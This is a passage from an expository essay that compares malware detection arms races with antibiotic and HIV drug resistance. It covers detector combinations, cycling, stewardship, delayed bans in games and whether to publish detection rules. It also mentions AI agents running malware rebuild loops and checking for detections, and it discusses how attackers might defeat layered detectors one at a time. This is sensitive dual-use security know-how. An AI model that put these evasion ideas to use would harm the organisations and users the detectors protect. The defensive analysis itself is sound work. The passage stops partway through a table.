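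But the defenders mostly learned narrow things, such as one packer's unpacking code, one tool's set of changes or the traits of one malware family. They lost ground again when the attacker used a new kind of change. In the contests run by Menéndez and Luo, people devised the new kinds of change, and automated search or testing then picked the best settings. The race stopped in the experiment by Jurečková and colleagues, where nobody supplied new kinds of change.

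Menéndez and colleagues thought this division of labour was permanent, writing in 2021 that automatic methods can make the most of a given type of attack or defence but that breakthroughs require human ingenuity. Language models make this much less certain, because they can write new code instead of choosing from a fixed list of changes. If they can keep producing new kinds of disguise, retraining, which defeated the tool in Jurečková and colleagues' experiment, may never catch up. If their rewrites have a lot in common, or if the program's behaviour reveals it however the code looks, a few rounds of retraining may be enough.

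None of the three experiments used a language model to rewrite malware, so none can settle this. Tran and colleagues come closest because they trained Android classifiers on a language model's rewrites, but the defender adapted only once and the attacker did not adapt in response.

The missing experiment would test a rebuild loop run by AI agents against a detector that its makers keep updating, over many rounds on an isolated network. The experimenters would have to check that each variant still works, keep the false-positive rate low enough for an office to tolerate, and let the detector monitor behaviour as well as files. Recording how long each side takes to respond would give measured values for *D* and *A*. Two comparison runs, one with a frozen detector and one with a frozen attacker, would measure how much of the outcome was due to adaptation.

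The team should also keep every version of the malware and the detector for a time-shift experiment, which tests each version of one against each version of the other. Ten rounds would give 100 pairings, which could help show whether the race was escalating or cycling. If the evasion rate fell almost to zero, the team could hand the attack to a language model the detector had never trained against. The detectors in *REPLICANT* failed this kind of test when their attacker was given new changes to make.

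Luo has registered plans to run a round lasting several days and to test against an attack-simulation tool built by others. Both would fix weaknesses in the existing work, but neither plan includes a language model that rewrites code.

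## Using several defences together or in turn

In the adaptation experiments, a detector that had learned to stop one kind of change often failed against another. Defenders could respond by using several detectors with different weaknesses, either together or in turn. Doctors have tried both approaches with drugs. Three-drug combinations turned HIV from a fatal infection into a chronic one, but trials of antibiotic rotation in hospitals have been disappointing.

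### Three drugs against HIV

*Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) reports that resistance to the first HIV drugs evolved in nearly every patient within six months. A single mutation was often enough to cause it. Three-drug therapy began in 1995. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* explains that doctors choose the three drugs so that a mutation that defeats one does not protect the virus against the other two.

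Suppose a patient produces 10¹⁰ new virus particles a day, and each has a 3 × 10⁻⁵ chance of carrying the mutation that defeats a given drug. (That is the mutation rate per letter of the genome in Perelson and Ribeiro (2013), *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*.) If the mutations arise independently, the number of new particles a day that resist *k* given drugs is

10¹⁰ × (3 × 10⁻⁵)ᵏ.

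A mutant also has to multiply. Perelson and Ribeiro's best estimate is that each infected cell infects about eight others if nothing stops the virus. The last column of the table assumes that each drug independently blocks 90% of new infections by virus that isn't resistant to it.

| Virus resists | New mutants a day | Cells that each infected cell goes on to infect |
|---|---|---|
| One given drug | 300,000 | 0.08 |
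| Two given drugs | 9 | 0.8 |
| All three drugs | 0.0003 | 8 |

A triple mutant would appear about once in ten years. Even this overstates the rate, because most virus particles never infect a cell. With Perelson and Ribeiro's estimate of about 100 million newly infected cells a day, the wait is about a thousand years.

The last column matters as much as the rarity of triple mutants. If single mutants could spread, the virus could accumulate the three mutations one at a time. With three drugs present, single and double mutants die out before they can acquire the remaining mutations.

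Even so, three drugs don't always prevent resistance. In one trial that Feder and colleagues re-examined, 79 of 327 patients on three drugs had resistant virus within two years. The virus resisted one drug in 35 of these patients, two in 36, and all three in only eight. The single drug was always lamivudine, and the two drugs were lamivudine and nelfinavir in all but one case. The virus had apparently evolved resistance to the drugs one after another, in much the same order in each patient.

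Feder and colleagues think this can happen because the three drugs aren't always present together throughout the body. They leave the body at different rates after a missed dose, and some reach certain tissues poorly. Wherever only one drug is active, a single mutation helps, and the mutant can multiply until another mutation occurs. The explanation is plausible, but few models include both three drugs and chance mutations, so nobody has yet matched it closely to patient data.

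### Three detectors on one computer

The same multiplication makes layers of detectors look extremely strong. If three detectors each miss 5% of new variants and their errors are independent, all three miss

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%,

or one variant in 8,000. An attacker who needs half a day per attempt would take about 11 years, on average, to find one.

Suppose that 1% of variants exploit a weakness that all three detectors share. The joint miss rate is then at least 1%, which is 80 times higher, and the attacker needs at most 50 days. Adding a fourth detector with the same weakness would not bring the rate below 1%.

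Layers also affect false alarms. The table is based on an assumed false-positive rate of 0.1% for each detector and the assumption that false alarms are independent. In the shared-weakness column, 1% of variants get past all three detectors, and their other misses are independent.

| Raise an alarm when | Missed, independent errors | Missed, shared weakness | False alarms per million harmless files |
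|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags the file | 0.0125% | 1.0% | 3,000 |
| Two of the three flag it | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3 |
| All three flag it | 14% | 13% | Almost none |

If detectors make independent errors, acting on any single alarm misses far less malware than a majority vote does. Most of that advantage disappears when the detectors share a weakness, but the extra false alarms remain, which supports the majority vote that Schrom and colleagues suggested. The figure of three false alarms per million is optimistic, though, because detectors can also flag the same harmless programs, as several scanners did with packed programs in Menéndez and colleagues' study.

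An attacker may also be able to defeat the detectors one at a time, as HIV can develop resistance to drugs one at a time. If the attacker can test against each detector separately and keep each successful change, defeating all three takes an average of 60 attempts, 20 per detector, instead of 8,000. This works only if each new change doesn't undo the earlier ones. Defenders may also be able to prevent it by withholding access to the detectors.

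Some computers, like some tissues, don't get the full combination of defences. An office laptop on a home network loses the protection of the office firewall. GTG-20006 deliberately created such a gap with malware that blocked security updates.

### How often detectors miss the same files

Engineers commonly recommend several different layers of defence. In *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, an early study of antivirus products, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues noted that evidence for the benefit of diversity was rare. There is now more evidence about how similar the products are.

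Antivirus products from different brands are not fully independent. *MalDICT* (2023), a set of malware collections for research, includes verdicts from 11 antivirus products that use the BitDefender engine to some degree. Other products have the same owner or copy each other's verdicts. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that uses antivirus verdicts to sort malware into families, therefore counts related products that agree as a single vote. According to the paper, some of the correlation between products has other causes, which researchers understand poorly.

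Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* that VirusTotal engines within certain groups are strongly correlated, and that researchers shouldn't treat them as independent. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) cites a study of 734,000 programs and about 80 engines that found highly correlated groups but no overall consensus. Choosing products from different groups should therefore help.

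It is harder to say how much combining defences helps. In *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015), McAfee and Symantec together flagged 96% of the malware, and adding Kaspersky raised this to 98%. Kaspersky therefore missed about half of the files the other two both missed. It presumably missed much less than half of all the malware, so the three products tended to miss the same files. The combined rates were probably also higher than they would be in real use, partly because much of the malware was more than two years old.

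EMBER2024 contains a more extreme example, the 6,315 malicious files that about 70 products all missed at first. Even if every product had a terrible record and missed 80% of brand-new malware, all 70 would miss the same file only about once in six million if their errors were independent. It would then take some 38 billion malicious files to produce 6,315 such cases. The products must therefore miss largely the same files, at least in the first hours after a file appears.

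Learned detectors can also fail together because many of them train on similar files with labels from the same antivirus products. In Joyce and colleagues' collection, 12 malware families account for 34% of the malicious files, while 3,124 families have five files or fewer. Two detectors trained on such data will probably both be weak on the rare families, even if one is a neural network and the other a set of decision trees.

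Detectors that use different kinds of evidence should miss fewer of the same samples. In Unit 42's study, other checks caught the fake recipe app that the file detector had missed. This single case shows a combination working as intended, but it isn't enough to estimate how often all the checks would miss the same malware.

Of the strategies for managing drug resistance, combination carries over best to malware. It depends on the detectors sharing few weaknesses and all being active wherever the malware might run. Using three products with the same engine is almost like giving a patient the same drug under three names.

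### Taking antibiotics in turn

Giving every hospital patient several antibiotics at once would add side effects, so hospitals have also tried to slow resistance by varying which drug each patient gets. In cycling, a hospital makes one antibiotic its first choice for weeks or months and then switches to another. Resistant strains should decline while their drug is out of use, because resistance is then a disadvantage. In mixing, the hospital gives different drugs to different patients at the same time.

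In *Ecological theory suggests that antimicrobial cycling will not reduce antimicrobial resistance* (2004), Bergstrom, Lo and Lipsitch used a mathematical model of a hospital to compare cycling antibiotics with mixing them. They predicted that cycling was unlikely to reduce resistance and might even make it harder to control, and that mixing would do better. Bacteria live in patients and spread between them, so during a six-week period of cycling, a strain that moves to the next bed usually meets the drug it has just survived. If the hospital mixes three drugs equally, the strain meets a different one two times out of three. According to the University of Washington's *cycling antibiotics ineffective study shows* (2004), many hospitals already mix antibiotics unintentionally, because doctors prefer different drugs.

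*The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance* (van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2018) reports a large later trial that compared the two strategies in eight intensive care units in five European countries. Each unit used each strategy for nine months, in random order, with a month between them. The preferred drug rotated among three groups of antibiotics, every six weeks during cycling and with every new course of treatment during mixing. The researchers swabbed every patient in the unit once a month.

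Van Duijn and colleagues found resistant bacteria in 23% of patients during cycling (168 of 745) and 22% during mixing (184 of 853), and deaths in the units didn't differ either. They recommended neither strategy. The trial was designed to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one. It also compared the two strategies only with each other, not with ordinary prescribing, so both might have helped a little, or neither.

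In a later analysis, *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing*, van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2022) followed individual patients who had tested negative at first. Of these patients, 7.3% picked up resistant bacteria during cycling and 5.1% during mixing. The difference is in the direction predicted in 2004, but chance could explain it. Staff also took fewer samples during mixing, so they may have missed some cases.

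The theory was never as clearly in favour of mixing as it seemed. Beardmore, Peña-Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Antibiotic Cycling and Antibiotic Mixing*, give a simple example. Suppose 90% of infections resist drug A and 10% resist drug B. If half the patients get each drug, 50% receive one that works:

½ × 10% + ½ × 90% = 50%.

If everyone gets drug B, 90% receive a drug that works, compared with 10% if everyone gets A. As resistance changes, the best strategy in this model is to keep switching to whichever drug currently faces less resistance, and the worst is to keep switching to the one facing more. Both are forms of cycling, and mixing performs somewhere between them. Whether cycling does better than mixing therefore depends on whether the switches follow the resistance data.

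But hospitals rarely have perfect data. *Effects of Antibiotic Cycling Policy* describes a hospital that used a statistical analysis of its past infections to plan its cycling. The analysis predicted fewer infections with MRSA (a bacterium that resists many antibiotics) and with *C. difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea. Instead, *C. difficile* infections stayed level, and MRSA became more common until the hospital returned to its usual policy. One other group of bacteria became less resistant to two of the drugs. A German guideline, *Strategies to enhance rational use of antibiotics in hospital*, advises against scheduled cycling as a way to reverse resistance.

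### Taking detectors in turn

Scheduled cycling looks even less promising against malware than against bacteria. It relies on resistance fading while a drug is out of use, but an attacker's stored disguises don't fade. The company could retrain the detector while it is out of use, but the benefit would come from the retraining, which doesn't require withdrawing the detector.

Mixing detectors can help more. If a network of 90 computers has each of three detectors on 30 machines, a ransomware variant that evades only one detector can still be caught on 60 machines when it tries to lock the whole network. After the first detection, the company can send out a signature to protect the other 30. Mixing antibiotics has no such effect, because a drug that works for one patient doesn't improve the drug another patient is taking.

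A spy who needs only one computer has a one-in-three chance of reaching one whose detector misses the malware. Running all three detectors on every computer would protect better against the spy, but would use more computing time and probably raise more false alarms. Mixing can therefore replace combination here when computing time is limited, but mostly against attacks that have to spread, and only if the detectors miss different variants and each detection is shared across the computers.

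Informed switching, in which a defender uses whichever detector currently misses the least malware, is limited by a shortage of data, as it is in hospitals. A hospital laboratory can at least culture a swab to see which drugs fail, but a company learns what its detector missed only after something else has found it.

A moving-target defence keeps a pool of learned models and changes which one it uses, or regenerates the models from time to time, so that attackers can't rely on what they learned before. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) is the first comparison of several such defences on Android and Windows malware. It also includes some ordinary detectors and voting schemes.

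The defences performed poorly, with average evasion rates across all of them of 72%, 69% and 90% in the three test collections when the attacker could see only verdicts. Two of the moving-target defences hardly changed in practice, because one regenerated its models only when it was idle and the other's selection method settled on a single model. These two did no better than defences that weren't designed to change.

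Two other defences, Morphence and StratDef, changed more and used a wider variety of models, and they held up better. An altered program that had evaded a static detector evaded it every time it was submitted again. Against StratDef, repeat attempts succeeded only about 54% of the time in two of the collections, but every time in the third. An attacker who knew more about the training data could often evade both defences.

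The rates may exaggerate the danger because the attacks altered lists of features rather than finished programs. Rashid and Such ruled out obviously invalid changes, but side effects could still have invalidated some of the others. They still thought the defensive approach was worth pursuing. They recommended that designers use very different kinds of model, have the defence change on its own schedule regardless of what its users do, and assume that attackers will learn the defence's settings.

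Switching between models at random achieves little that running them all together wouldn't. Suppose one of three models, chosen at random, scans a file each day, and a malware variant evades only one of them. Its chance of surviving a week is (1/3)⁷, or about one in 2,200. If all three models scanned the file and any one could raise the alarm, they would catch it on the first day. Harmless files are also scanned repeatedly, so a file that any of the models wrongly flags will probably raise an alarm within a few days. For a file that is scanned only once, such as an email attachment, random switching gives only the average performance of the three models.

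In Rashid and Such's tests, raising an alarm whenever any model did was among the most robust methods, but it had a much higher false-positive rate than most of the others. StratDef balanced robustness and false positives better. A moving target defence therefore seems useful mainly when running all the models together would be too slow or raise too many false alarms, and when the models really differ.

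Newer designs in neighbouring fields are hard to classify as either moving between defences or combining them. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) proposes a varied pool of models and combines their verdicts. *SAGE* (2025), which protects network intrusion detectors, chooses a defence for each sample based on the data, not on a schedule or at random, so it is closer to informed switching than to cycling.

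### When escaping one drug exposes bacteria to another

Rotation would work much better if resistance to one drug made bacteria easier to kill with the next, an effect called collateral sensitivity. For example, some bacteria resist one class of antibiotics by lowering the voltage across their cell membrane, which keeps the drug out. The pumps that remove other drugs run on that voltage, so those drugs can build up inside the cell. A doctor who knew which mutation would appear could choose the second drug in advance.

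Bacteria can become resistant in several ways, and each may have different side effects. Roy's calculation suggests that two populations would seldom become resistant in the same way, and a drug that exploits one form of resistance may be useless against another.

Even when the starting mutation is known, the outcome is uncertain. In *Risk-Averse Antibiotics Time Machine Problem*, Tuncer and Kocuk (2025) studied the related problem of choosing a series of drugs that returns resistant bacteria to their original, sensitive form. They classified the bacteria by which of four mutations they carry, and used repeated laboratory measurements of growth to estimate the probability of each genetic change under each drug. Because the measurements vary, they tested every plan on many possible sets of these probabilities.

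| Plan of five drugs, starting from one mutation | Average chance of success | Average in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for the best average | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Chosen to do well in bad cases | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The plan with the best average almost never works in the worst tenth of cases. A more cautious plan does only slightly worse on average and avoids most of that risk. It looks even better when the doctor can check which mutations are present before choosing each drug. These results are calculations from growth measurements, not treatments of patients. Tuncer and Kocuk note that researchers disagree about whether drug sequences can prevent resistance at all.

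### Pairing detectors

Detectors would have an equivalent of collateral sensitivity if altering malware to evade one detector made a second detector more likely to catch it. This requires more than a lack of shared weaknesses. Suppose the first detector misses 5% of variants and the second catches 80% of variants in general. If their misses were independent, the second would catch 80% of the variants that the first missed, and 1% of all variants would evade both. With collateral sensitivity, the second would catch more than 80% of the variants that the first missed, so fewer than 1% would evade both.

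| Effect of evading the first detector | Share of those variants that the second catches | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Helps against the second as well | 40% | 3% |
| Makes no difference to the second | 80% | 1% |
| Exposes the malware to the second | 95% | 0.25% |

Salman and colleagues found that altered programs were generally less effective against other detectors. This is encouraging, but it is evidence only against the worst version of the top row. It doesn't show that the altered programs were easier to catch than the originals.

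In Akil and colleagues' rewriting experiments, a second scanning service caught some variants more often than the original. This is weak evidence for the pattern in the bottom row, because the variants all came from one program.

Some pairs of detectors seem to be designed so that evading one makes malware easier for the other to catch. Packing hides a program's contents from a scanner that reads the file, but it makes the bytes look more random, and the program still has to unpack itself to run. Polymorphic viruses likewise exposed their unchanging body when they ran, a weakness that metamorphic viruses later removed.

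Attackers can search for a disguise that fools both detectors, whereas bacteria are limited to mutations that arise by chance. Pairing detectors is therefore most likely to keep working when the conflict comes from the malware's task. LONGSTREAM's developers could remove its conspicuous padding, but ransomware that slows down to look ordinary inevitably gives defenders more time.

Deliberate pairing has the least evidence of the strategies borrowed from medicine here. Researchers could test it using existing attacks. They would take variants made by several methods, select those that evade one detector, and measure whether a second detector, with its false-positive rate held fixed, catches them more often than it catches the originals. If the catch rate rose for only one method of disguise, attackers could evade the pair by switching to another.

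## Limiting what attackers learn from being detected

An attacker has to find out that one disguise has failed before trying another. Defenders may therefore be able to slow the arms race by controlling what attackers learn. The closest medical parallel is restricting antibiotics so that bacteria are exposed to them less often.

### Saving antibiotics for when they matter

Every use of an antibiotic favours resistant bacteria, even when the patient needs the drug. Misuse makes the problem worse, but *The ESKAPE Challenge* attributes resistance partly to how successfully medicine has adopted antibiotics.

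Doctors can avoid some of these uses with little harm to patients. If 100 children with ear infections take an antibiotic, about five have less pain after the first day because of it, according to the World Health Organization, while one patient in five gets side effects such as diarrhoea. The drug also kills harmless bacteria.

In 2017, WHO began sorting antibiotics into three groups. Access drugs, such as amoxicillin, are first or second choices for common infections and carry a lower risk of driving resistance. Watch drugs, such as ciprofloxacin, carry a higher risk, so doctors should use them only for certain infections, including those of the kidney. Reserve drugs are a last resort for life-threatening infections with bacteria that resist many other drugs. The groups don't rank drugs by strength, and an Access drug is the most effective choice for many infections.

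*WHO definitions for reserve antibiotics* (Zanichelli, Bartoszko and colleagues, 2025) reports that WHO had classified 268 antibiotics by 2025, 30 of them as Reserve. UN members have agreed that Access drugs should make up 70% of human antibiotic use by 2030. Bacteria can still become resistant to drugs on the Reserve list. Resistance to colistin, a Reserve drug, has risen steadily in the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* in China and Europe, and Zanichelli and colleagues give this as an example of the harm from inappropriate use.

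### What hospital programmes achieved

Hospitals restrict antibiotics through stewardship programmes. For example, a specialist may have to approve certain drugs, or may review doctors' prescriptions and give feedback. *Effect of antibiotic stewardship on the incidence of infection and colonisation* (Baur, Gladstone and colleagues, 2017) pooled 32 studies covering about nine million days of patient care. The programmes were associated with 51% fewer cases of multidrug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria (a large class that includes *E. coli*), 37% fewer cases of MRSA and 32% fewer *C. difficile* infections. Several other kinds of resistance didn't change significantly.

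Restricting particular antibiotics was associated with 23% less resistance, and reviewing prescriptions with 34% less. Cycling was associated with the largest reduction, 51%, but that figure comes from three studies that only compared resistance before and after cycling began, and one of the hospitals also restricted drugs and reviewed prescriptions. The later trial in eight intensive care units is better evidence, and it found no advantage for cycling over mixing.

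The size of the benefit depends heavily on how researchers measured it.

| Study design | Studies | Resistance after the programme began |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | 18 | 34% lower |
| Cohort study | 7 | 21% lower, but could be chance |
| Interrupted time series | 6 | 20% higher, but could be chance |

In a before-and-after comparison, any fall in resistance counts as an effect of the programme, whatever caused it. If a hospital starts a programme because resistance is unusually high, resistance will probably fall somewhat anyway. An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before and after the start, so it can allow for an existing trend. Six such studies are too few to rule out a benefit, but the real effect of stewardship is probably smaller than the headline figures.

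Using drugs sparingly also accounted for only part of the benefit. Resistance fell by 66% where hospitals improved hand hygiene at the same time, and by 17% where they didn't.

Later research gives clearer results for antibiotic use than for resistance. Zay Ya, Win and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Antimicrobial Stewardship Programs and Antibiotic Use Globally*, found that prescriptions fell by 10% and consumption by 28%, although they saw signs that less favourable studies had gone unpublished. They didn't measure resistance. *Context-specific impact of antimicrobial stewardship on antibiotic use and antibiotic resistance* compares wards that took part in a programme at two Vietnamese hospitals with wards that didn't. *E. coli* became less resistant to two groups of antibiotics in both hospitals. Resistance to carbapenems, another important group, fell in *Klebsiella* at one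 hospital and rose at the other.

### What makes a detector easier to evade

Attackers can learn to evade a detector when they see its verdicts, which might take the form of an alarm, a deleted file, or an infected computer that stops sending reports. Scanning harmless files doesn't make the detector easier to evade, and neither does catching malware if the attacker never finds out. An attacker's exposure to a verdict is therefore comparable to a bacterium's exposure to an antibiotic, except that antibiotics select for resistance whether or not anyone learns anything.

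In the earlier model of the race, learning from each failure cut the average number of attempts an attacker needed from 100 to about six. Hiding the detector's verdicts would raise that number back towards 100.

The amount of detail in a verdict matters too. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possible explanations for a detection, so narrowing 1,000 explanations down to one takes about ten answers. A message that names the matching rule can give the same information at once. (Learned detectors weigh many features together, so a detection often has no single cause to find.)

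It is less certain how much attackers gain from verdicts in practice. GTG-20006's operators thought them useful enough to have agents monitor detections. But when Menéndez and colleagues used scanners' verdicts to guide an automated search, it did barely better than random settings.

The most basic advice in antibiotic stewardship, to use the drug less, doesn't carry over to malware detectors. Most ear infections clear up without treatment, but a computer infected with ransomware doesn't recover on its own. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine comparing antivirus software with antibiotics recommends sparing use only for antibiotics. For computers, it recommends stricter control over changes to them.

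### Closing criminal scanning services

An attacker who tests malware on VirusTotal may also give defenders a copy, as somebody did with HONESTCUE. Criminals therefore pay for private services that test malware against many antivirus products without alerting the vendors.

Police acted against one such service, AVCheck, on 27 May 2025. In *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced the seizure of four domains and their server, in coordination with the Dutch and Finnish police. The sites offered scanning and crypting, the use of software to make malware harder to detect. Undercover investigators had bought services from the sites and linked them to known ransomware groups.

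Criminals had used the sites for more than a decade, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. Crypting services cost $15 to $1,000, depending on how many tests a customer wanted. The FBI linked one seized site to at least 37 other investigations. Police also seized AVCheck's user database, which contained email addresses and payment details, according to TechNadu's *Operation Endgame*.

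A Dutch official, Matthijs Jaspers, said the action would disrupt criminals early and prevent victims. That is plausible for customers who relied on AVCheck, and the database may lead police to some of them. But an attacker can install ordinary security products on a test machine and watch how they respond. At least six months after the seizure, Anthropic disrupted an operation in which GTG-20006's agents were checking for detections. Closing a scanning service therefore mainly affects criminals who can't set up their own tests, and coding agents are likely to shrink that group.

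Public scanners could also reveal less by requiring registration, or by showing anonymous visitors a single warning instead of about 70 separate verdicts. A small business owner checking a suspicious invoice would then get less help, and so would independent researchers. Fewer people might upload files, so new malware would take longer to reach the companies that analyse it.

Restrictions could also drive attackers to test privately, where they get the same answers without giving defenders samples. Showing unknown users less detail therefore seems better than refusing their files.

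### Delayed bans in online games

Game companies have openly delayed their responses to cheating for years. Cheat makers sell programs that, for example, aim a player's weapon automatically, and they update these programs when anti-cheat software starts to detect them. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, was already banning cheaters in delayed waves to slow this cycle of detection and updates when *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (2011) appeared.

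Riot Games does the same in its shooter VALORANT. The company often detects a cheater immediately but waits before issuing a ban, according to *Vanguard x VALORANT* by Chavez, a data engineer on Riot's anti-cheat team. If bans were immediate, a cheat maker could change the program, open a new account and quickly learn whether the change had worked. Chavez says the delay keeps detection methods useful for longer.

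Riot has also published figures for another of its games, League of Legends. After it introduced its Vanguard anti-cheat software there, the number of games a cheater could play before being banned fell from more than 45 to fewer than ten. mirageofpenguins writes in */dev*, a series of articles by Riot's developers, that the remaining delay is mostly deliberate. Cheating also fell, to about one ranked game in 200. But Vanguard prevents many cheats from running at all, so these figures don't show how much the delay contributed.

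The same model shows when waiting helps. Suppose defenders need *D* days to find a new variant and then deliberately wait *w* days before blocking it. The malware runs for *D* + *w* days in each round. The wait reduces the share of time in which it runs only if the attacker's replacement time grows by a factor of more than

(*D* + *w*) ÷ *D*.

If *D* is five days and *w* is ten, the factor is three, so the delay helps only if an attacker who used to need half a day now needs more than a day and a half. That seems achievable if the attacker has to wait ten days for each verdict. But if defenders can find a variant in three hours, the same wait helps only if the attacker takes 81 times as long, or more than 40 days, so deliberate delay hurts the fastest defenders most.

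Game companies can also repair much of the damage from delaying a ban. Players who meet a cheater before the ban may lose ranking points, and Chavez describes a planned feature that would give the points back. A security company can't undo the theft of a ministry's mail, and waiting even an hour to block ransomware may be too long.

A game company also has more control over when cheaters learn they have been detected, because it issues bans from its own servers. In an earlier article, Riot Games' */dev* explains that moving checks to the server helps hide them behind "seemingly arbitrary bans". A security company can run some checks on its servers, but much of its product has to run on customers' computers, and an attacker can be a customer.

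With malware, it makes more sense to delay explaining a detection than to delay responding to it. A security product can stop ransomware immediately without showing which method caught it. The attacker may still notice that the malware has stopped running, but will know less about what to change. The customer also gets less information, which makes it harder to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

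### Detectors held in reserve

A company can also hold back a detection method until it badly needs it. Riot appears to do something like this. In the League of Legends article, mirageofpenguins looks forward to turning on "more of Vanguard" for the cheat makers who haven't given up. A company can also run different checks on players it considers riskier, as doctors keep Reserve drugs for selected patients.

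A Reserve antibiotic stays effective because bacteria that never meet a drug aren't directly selected for resistance to it, though they can be selected for it indirectly. *Mutations leading to ceftolozane/tazobactam and imipenem/cilastatin/relebactam resistance during in vivo exposure* describes *P. aeruginosa* that became resistant to three drugs for highly resistant infections after exposure to only one of them. *Allogenous Selection of Mutational Collateral Resistance* reports that older drugs may likewise select for resistance to newer drugs in the same family. *Characterization of antibiotic resistomes by reprogrammed bacteriophage-enabled functional metagenomics in clinical strains* found as many resistance genes against recently developed antibiotics as against old ones.

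A reserved detector could fail in the same way as the one already in use if the two are too similar. If both rely on how random a file's bytes look, an attacker who makes the bytes look more ordinary to evade the first detector also makes progress against the second, without ever encountering it. A reserve should therefore use different evidence from the detector in use, just as detectors that work together should use different evidence from each other.

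Concept drift causes a second problem, which a stored drug doesn't have. Without updates, Haque and colleagues' Android detector was missing about half of new malware within three years, although no attacker had been testing variants against that particular model. A company that kept such a detector in reserve for two years would have protected its secrets but lost much of its value. A holiday break at Riot gives a smaller example from a detector in use. No updates could go out, and VALORANT had more cheaters for a few weeks, as Koskinas, in *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record*, acknowledges. (Koskinas is the person who writes as mirageofpenguins.)

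Defenders can retrain a reserved detector, but they need new labels to do so, and they still won't know how well it works on real computers. They can find out by running it silently, recording its verdicts without acting on them. This would expose drift and false alarms without revealing anything to attackers. Riot measures detection and banning separately, which suggests that it already runs detectors silently for some cheats.

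But a company that runs a detector silently may know that its customers are infected and do nothing. If the silent detector finds 20 infected computers a day that no other method catches, a 30-day trial leaves 600 computers unprotected. The company could have analysts check these alarms and step in when the damage would be severe. Each intervention might give the attacker a clue, but letting the damage happen to keep a method secret would be hard to justify to the customer. A silent test before release therefore seems reasonable only if it is short.

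### Secret rules and published rules

Valve doesn't publish the list of programs its anti-cheat system detects because the information would only benefit cheat developers, according to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*. The same argument applies to malware. If a company publishes a detection rule, attackers can learn what to change without risking detection.

Publication helps other defenders, though. Anthropic published technical traces of GTG-20006's operation, and says it hopes such reports will help other AI developers recognise similar activity and strengthen collective defences. A detection rule's value depends on how many companies use it as well as how long it works. In a hypothetical case, a rule that one company keeps secret works for 100 days and protects only that company's customers. If publication shortened its life to ten days but 20 similar companies used it,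 it would provide 200 company-days of protection instead of 100.

Outsiders can also find mistakes in published rules. Valve once wrongly banned more than 12,000 players of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 because its system reacted to files that Steam itself had updated, and it later reversed the bans. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* describes a more recent wave in which players insisted they were innocent and Valve had not yet commented, so nobody outside could tell whether the system had improved or gone wrong. Riot reports that fewer than one in 10,000 of its League of Legends bans is a genuine false positive, but players cannot check this figure. The maker of a harmless program that an antivirus product blocks is in much the same position.

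Secrecy may also delay attackers less than companies hope. *Identify As A Human Does* (2024) notes that cheat makers treat anti-cheat systems as black boxes and usually update their programs within days of a mass ban. The paper proposes HAWK, a detector that examines how people play rather than looking for particular cheats. Its designers argue that a cheat can't easily evade this and still give a player an unfair advantage. HAWK continued to work on data collected after a mass ban, when cheat makers would normally have updated their programs. But those updates were presumably a response to the game's own bans, so the result doesn't show how well HAWK would work against cheat makers trying to evade it.

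Publishing how a detector works does little harm if the detector relies on something an attacker can't change. In cryptography, designers assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except its secret key. The normal activity on a particular company's computers could work a little like a key, because an attacker who has read the detector's code still doesn't know what it has learned from that activity. But an attacker already inside the network could observe some of it, so this secret is weaker than a real key.

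Whether to publish a rule also depends on what the attacker already knows. Once a rebuild loop has replaced a detected file, publishing the old file's hash gives the attacker no new information and may help another company find an earlier infection. A telltale pattern in the code is more worth keeping secret. When Google described LONGSTREAM's daylight-saving checks, other defenders could look for them, but the malware's developers also had a reason to remove them.

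## Prevention, surveillance and tolerated infection

Attackers who learn how a detector works can change whatever it recognises. Learning that a company has repaired the flaw their malware uses helps them much less, because disguising the malware won't make the flaw usable again. Similarly, in medicine, drugs often stop working within years, while vaccines usually keep working.

### Why vaccines outlast drugs

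Six years after penicillin came into use, most samples of *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to it. But most human vaccines still protect people decades or even centuries after their introduction, and smallpox never evolved a strain that could spread between vaccinated people. In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, Kennedy and Read (2017) argue that vaccines last because they act early and on many targets.

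Doctors usually start a drug once the patient has symptoms, when the pathogen is already numerous. If a resistance mutation arises once in 100 million copies, a population of ten billion contains about 100 resistant mutants before the first dose. A vaccine that holds the population to ten million reduces the expected number to 0.1. Real vaccines can achieve this thousandfold reduction, since tuberculosis vaccination in rodents lowered peak bacterial numbers by a factor of 100 to 100,000. Early action also limits spread. People who catch whooping cough despite vaccination pass it on 85% less.

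The effect of the HIV drug AZT depends on when it is taken. HIV routinely evolves resistance in patients who take AZT alone, but the drug cut the risk of infection fivefold among healthcare workers who took it just after exposure. However, if a resistant strain is already circulating, preventive treatment helps it spread.

A drug often blocks one step in one chemical pathway, whereas a vaccine typically trains the immune system against several proteins, each with several antibody binding sites. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the toxin. A mutant would have to escape many of them at once, and then escape a different set in the next person. Measles virus mutates about as fast as other RNA viruses and easily escapes single antibodies in the laboratory, so a low mutation rate doesn't explain why its vaccine still works.

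Where pathogens have escaped a vaccine, Kennedy and Read find that at least one of the two advantages was missing.

| Vaccine against | What was missing | How the pathogen escaped |
|---|---|---|
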